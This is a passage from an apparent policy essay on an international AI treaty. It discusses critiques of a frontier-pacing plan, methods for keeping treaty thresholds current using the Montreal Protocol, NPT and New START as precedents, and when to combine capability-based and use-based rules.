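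Other critics distrust the plan's proponents. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb its fixed costs while small ones can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had criticized the September essay on the grounds that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and had questioned whether the industry should police itself. The November plan partly addresses the concern about self-policing, since it would give the government power to block models.

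Sacks's point about costs is a good reason to exempt small developers from the waiting period. Automated research is most dangerous where a company has both a leading model and a lot of computing power, so the exemption would add little risk. The same exemption would be a mistake in the biological clause, because even a small model can be dangerous in biology.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports little enthusiasm for Amodei's proposal outside Anthropic. But OpenAI's leaders published a related proposal the same day for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, under which companies would prove their safeguards before crossing each limit. Google DeepMind's chair, Demis Hassabis, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. So far the companies have accepted only voluntary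 terms. In September six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and no new federal law had followed by early December.

### Keeping the agreement current

Every clause except the nuclear one depends on numbers in an annex, and those numbers will go out of date. Other treaties have used several methods of updating, some much faster than others.

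| Method | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Tighten a limit already in the treaty | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1990 adjustments | 8 months from adoption to effect |
| Amend the treaty | Montreal Protocol, 1990 amendment | 25 months from adoption to effect |
| Add a protocol to a framework convention | Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases | Almost 13 years from the convention's adoption to the protocol's taking effect |
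| Produce a new scientific assessment | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, fifth to sixth reports | More than 8 years |
| Hold a review conference | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Every 5 years |
| Let the treaty expire | New START, on American and Russian nuclear weapons | 15 years, including one extension |

The Montreal Protocol offers the best comparison, because its parties adopted adjustments and an amendment at the same meeting in London. The adjustments sped up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covered and bound every party automatically. The amendment added new chemicals and bound only the states that ratified it. An AI treaty could use the faster adjustment procedure to change a compute threshold, a test level or a waiting period.

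Even eight months is longer than open-weight models have recently taken to match closed ones. The authority therefore needs an emergency power:

> The authority may change any number in the annex on 30 days' notice. The change lapses after one year unless two-thirds of the parties confirm it.

The one-year limit should make states less afraid of giving power to a technical body. States would also have to write their own laws to refer to the latest version of the annex, or a parliament would have to approve each change. In 2006 an American appeals court held that later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide were not binding law in the United States.

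The authority should base its decisions on the work of a standing scientific body, which would have to report faster than the climate panel does. Full editions of the *International AI Safety Report* have come out about a year apart, with shorter updates in between. Scholefield and colleagues cite research recommending that a United Nations panel cover AI's benefits as well as its risks, so that more countries take part.

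Review conferences are too slow to keep thresholds up to date, and they can end without an agreed document, as those for the Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 2015 and 2022. Such conferences are better suited to deciding whether an AI treaty still addresses the right dangers.

Some lawyers favour a framework convention, which sets out general duties first and leaves the details to later protocols. A binding protocol to the ozone convention was in force in under four years, but one to the climate convention took more than three times as long. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, advise listing the expected protocols and their negotiation dates at the start.

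Expiry dates force governments to reconsider a rule, but the rule may expire at a bad moment. New START ended in February 2026 with no successor ready. The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995, after an initial term of 25 years. In a combined agreement, the compute threshold could lapse after three years unless the parties renew it, since an old threshold may no longer protect anyone. The bans on making biological weapons and on delegating nuclear launches to AI should have no end date.

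### When one rule is better than two

A combined agreement has the weaknesses of both kinds of rule. Its thresholds go out of date, its tests miss some abilities, and enforcing its bans on use depends on evidence that offenders hide. It also gives negotiators more to argue about, because they have to agree on both kinds of rule.

Two imperfect rules can prevent more misuse together than either can alone. Suppose a capability-based rule would prevent 60% of attempts to misuse a model and a use-based rule 30%. If the rules failed independently, together they would prevent 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 72%. But the failures often coincide. A secret state laboratory with its own chips could escape both rules, in which case the second would not stop it but would still add paperwork for everyone else. The combination works best against criminals, small groups and careless companies, who may escape one rule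 but not the other.

The two parts can also undermine each other if a company treats passing a test as permission for whatever its customers do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that federal rules should set a minimum standard. A treaty could adopt both principles by stating that complying with one part does not excuse breaching another, and that any party may pass stricter laws.

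Separate protocols would keep a dispute over one subject from blocking the rest. A state can join the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons by accepting only two of its protocols. But governments might accept the nuclear protocol, which requires little of them, and reject those that limit their own companies. The biological clause's ban on use and its controls on release should therefore stay in the same protocol, because the ban is weak without the controls.

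A use-based rule is enough when the model's capability hardly affects the harm. An employer can discriminate with a very simple program, so a capability threshold would only exempt some employers from the rule. A narrow design ban is enough for a system with no lawful purpose, such as a model trained solely to make pathogens deadlier.

A capability-based rule should stand alone if a model would be catastrophic no matter who ran it. No list of permitted uses would make such a model safe, so the draft by Scher and colleagues rightly prohibits the training itself. This prohibition would also stop a lot of harmless work, so the case for it depends on how likely such a model is.

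If the United States and China were willing to sign only one sentence on nuclear weapons now, they should sign "Only people may decide to use a nuclear weapon" and leave rules on codes and connections for later. Compliance with it would be hard to check, but the longer clause would be nearly as hard to check, and waiting for it could mean that neither is agreed.
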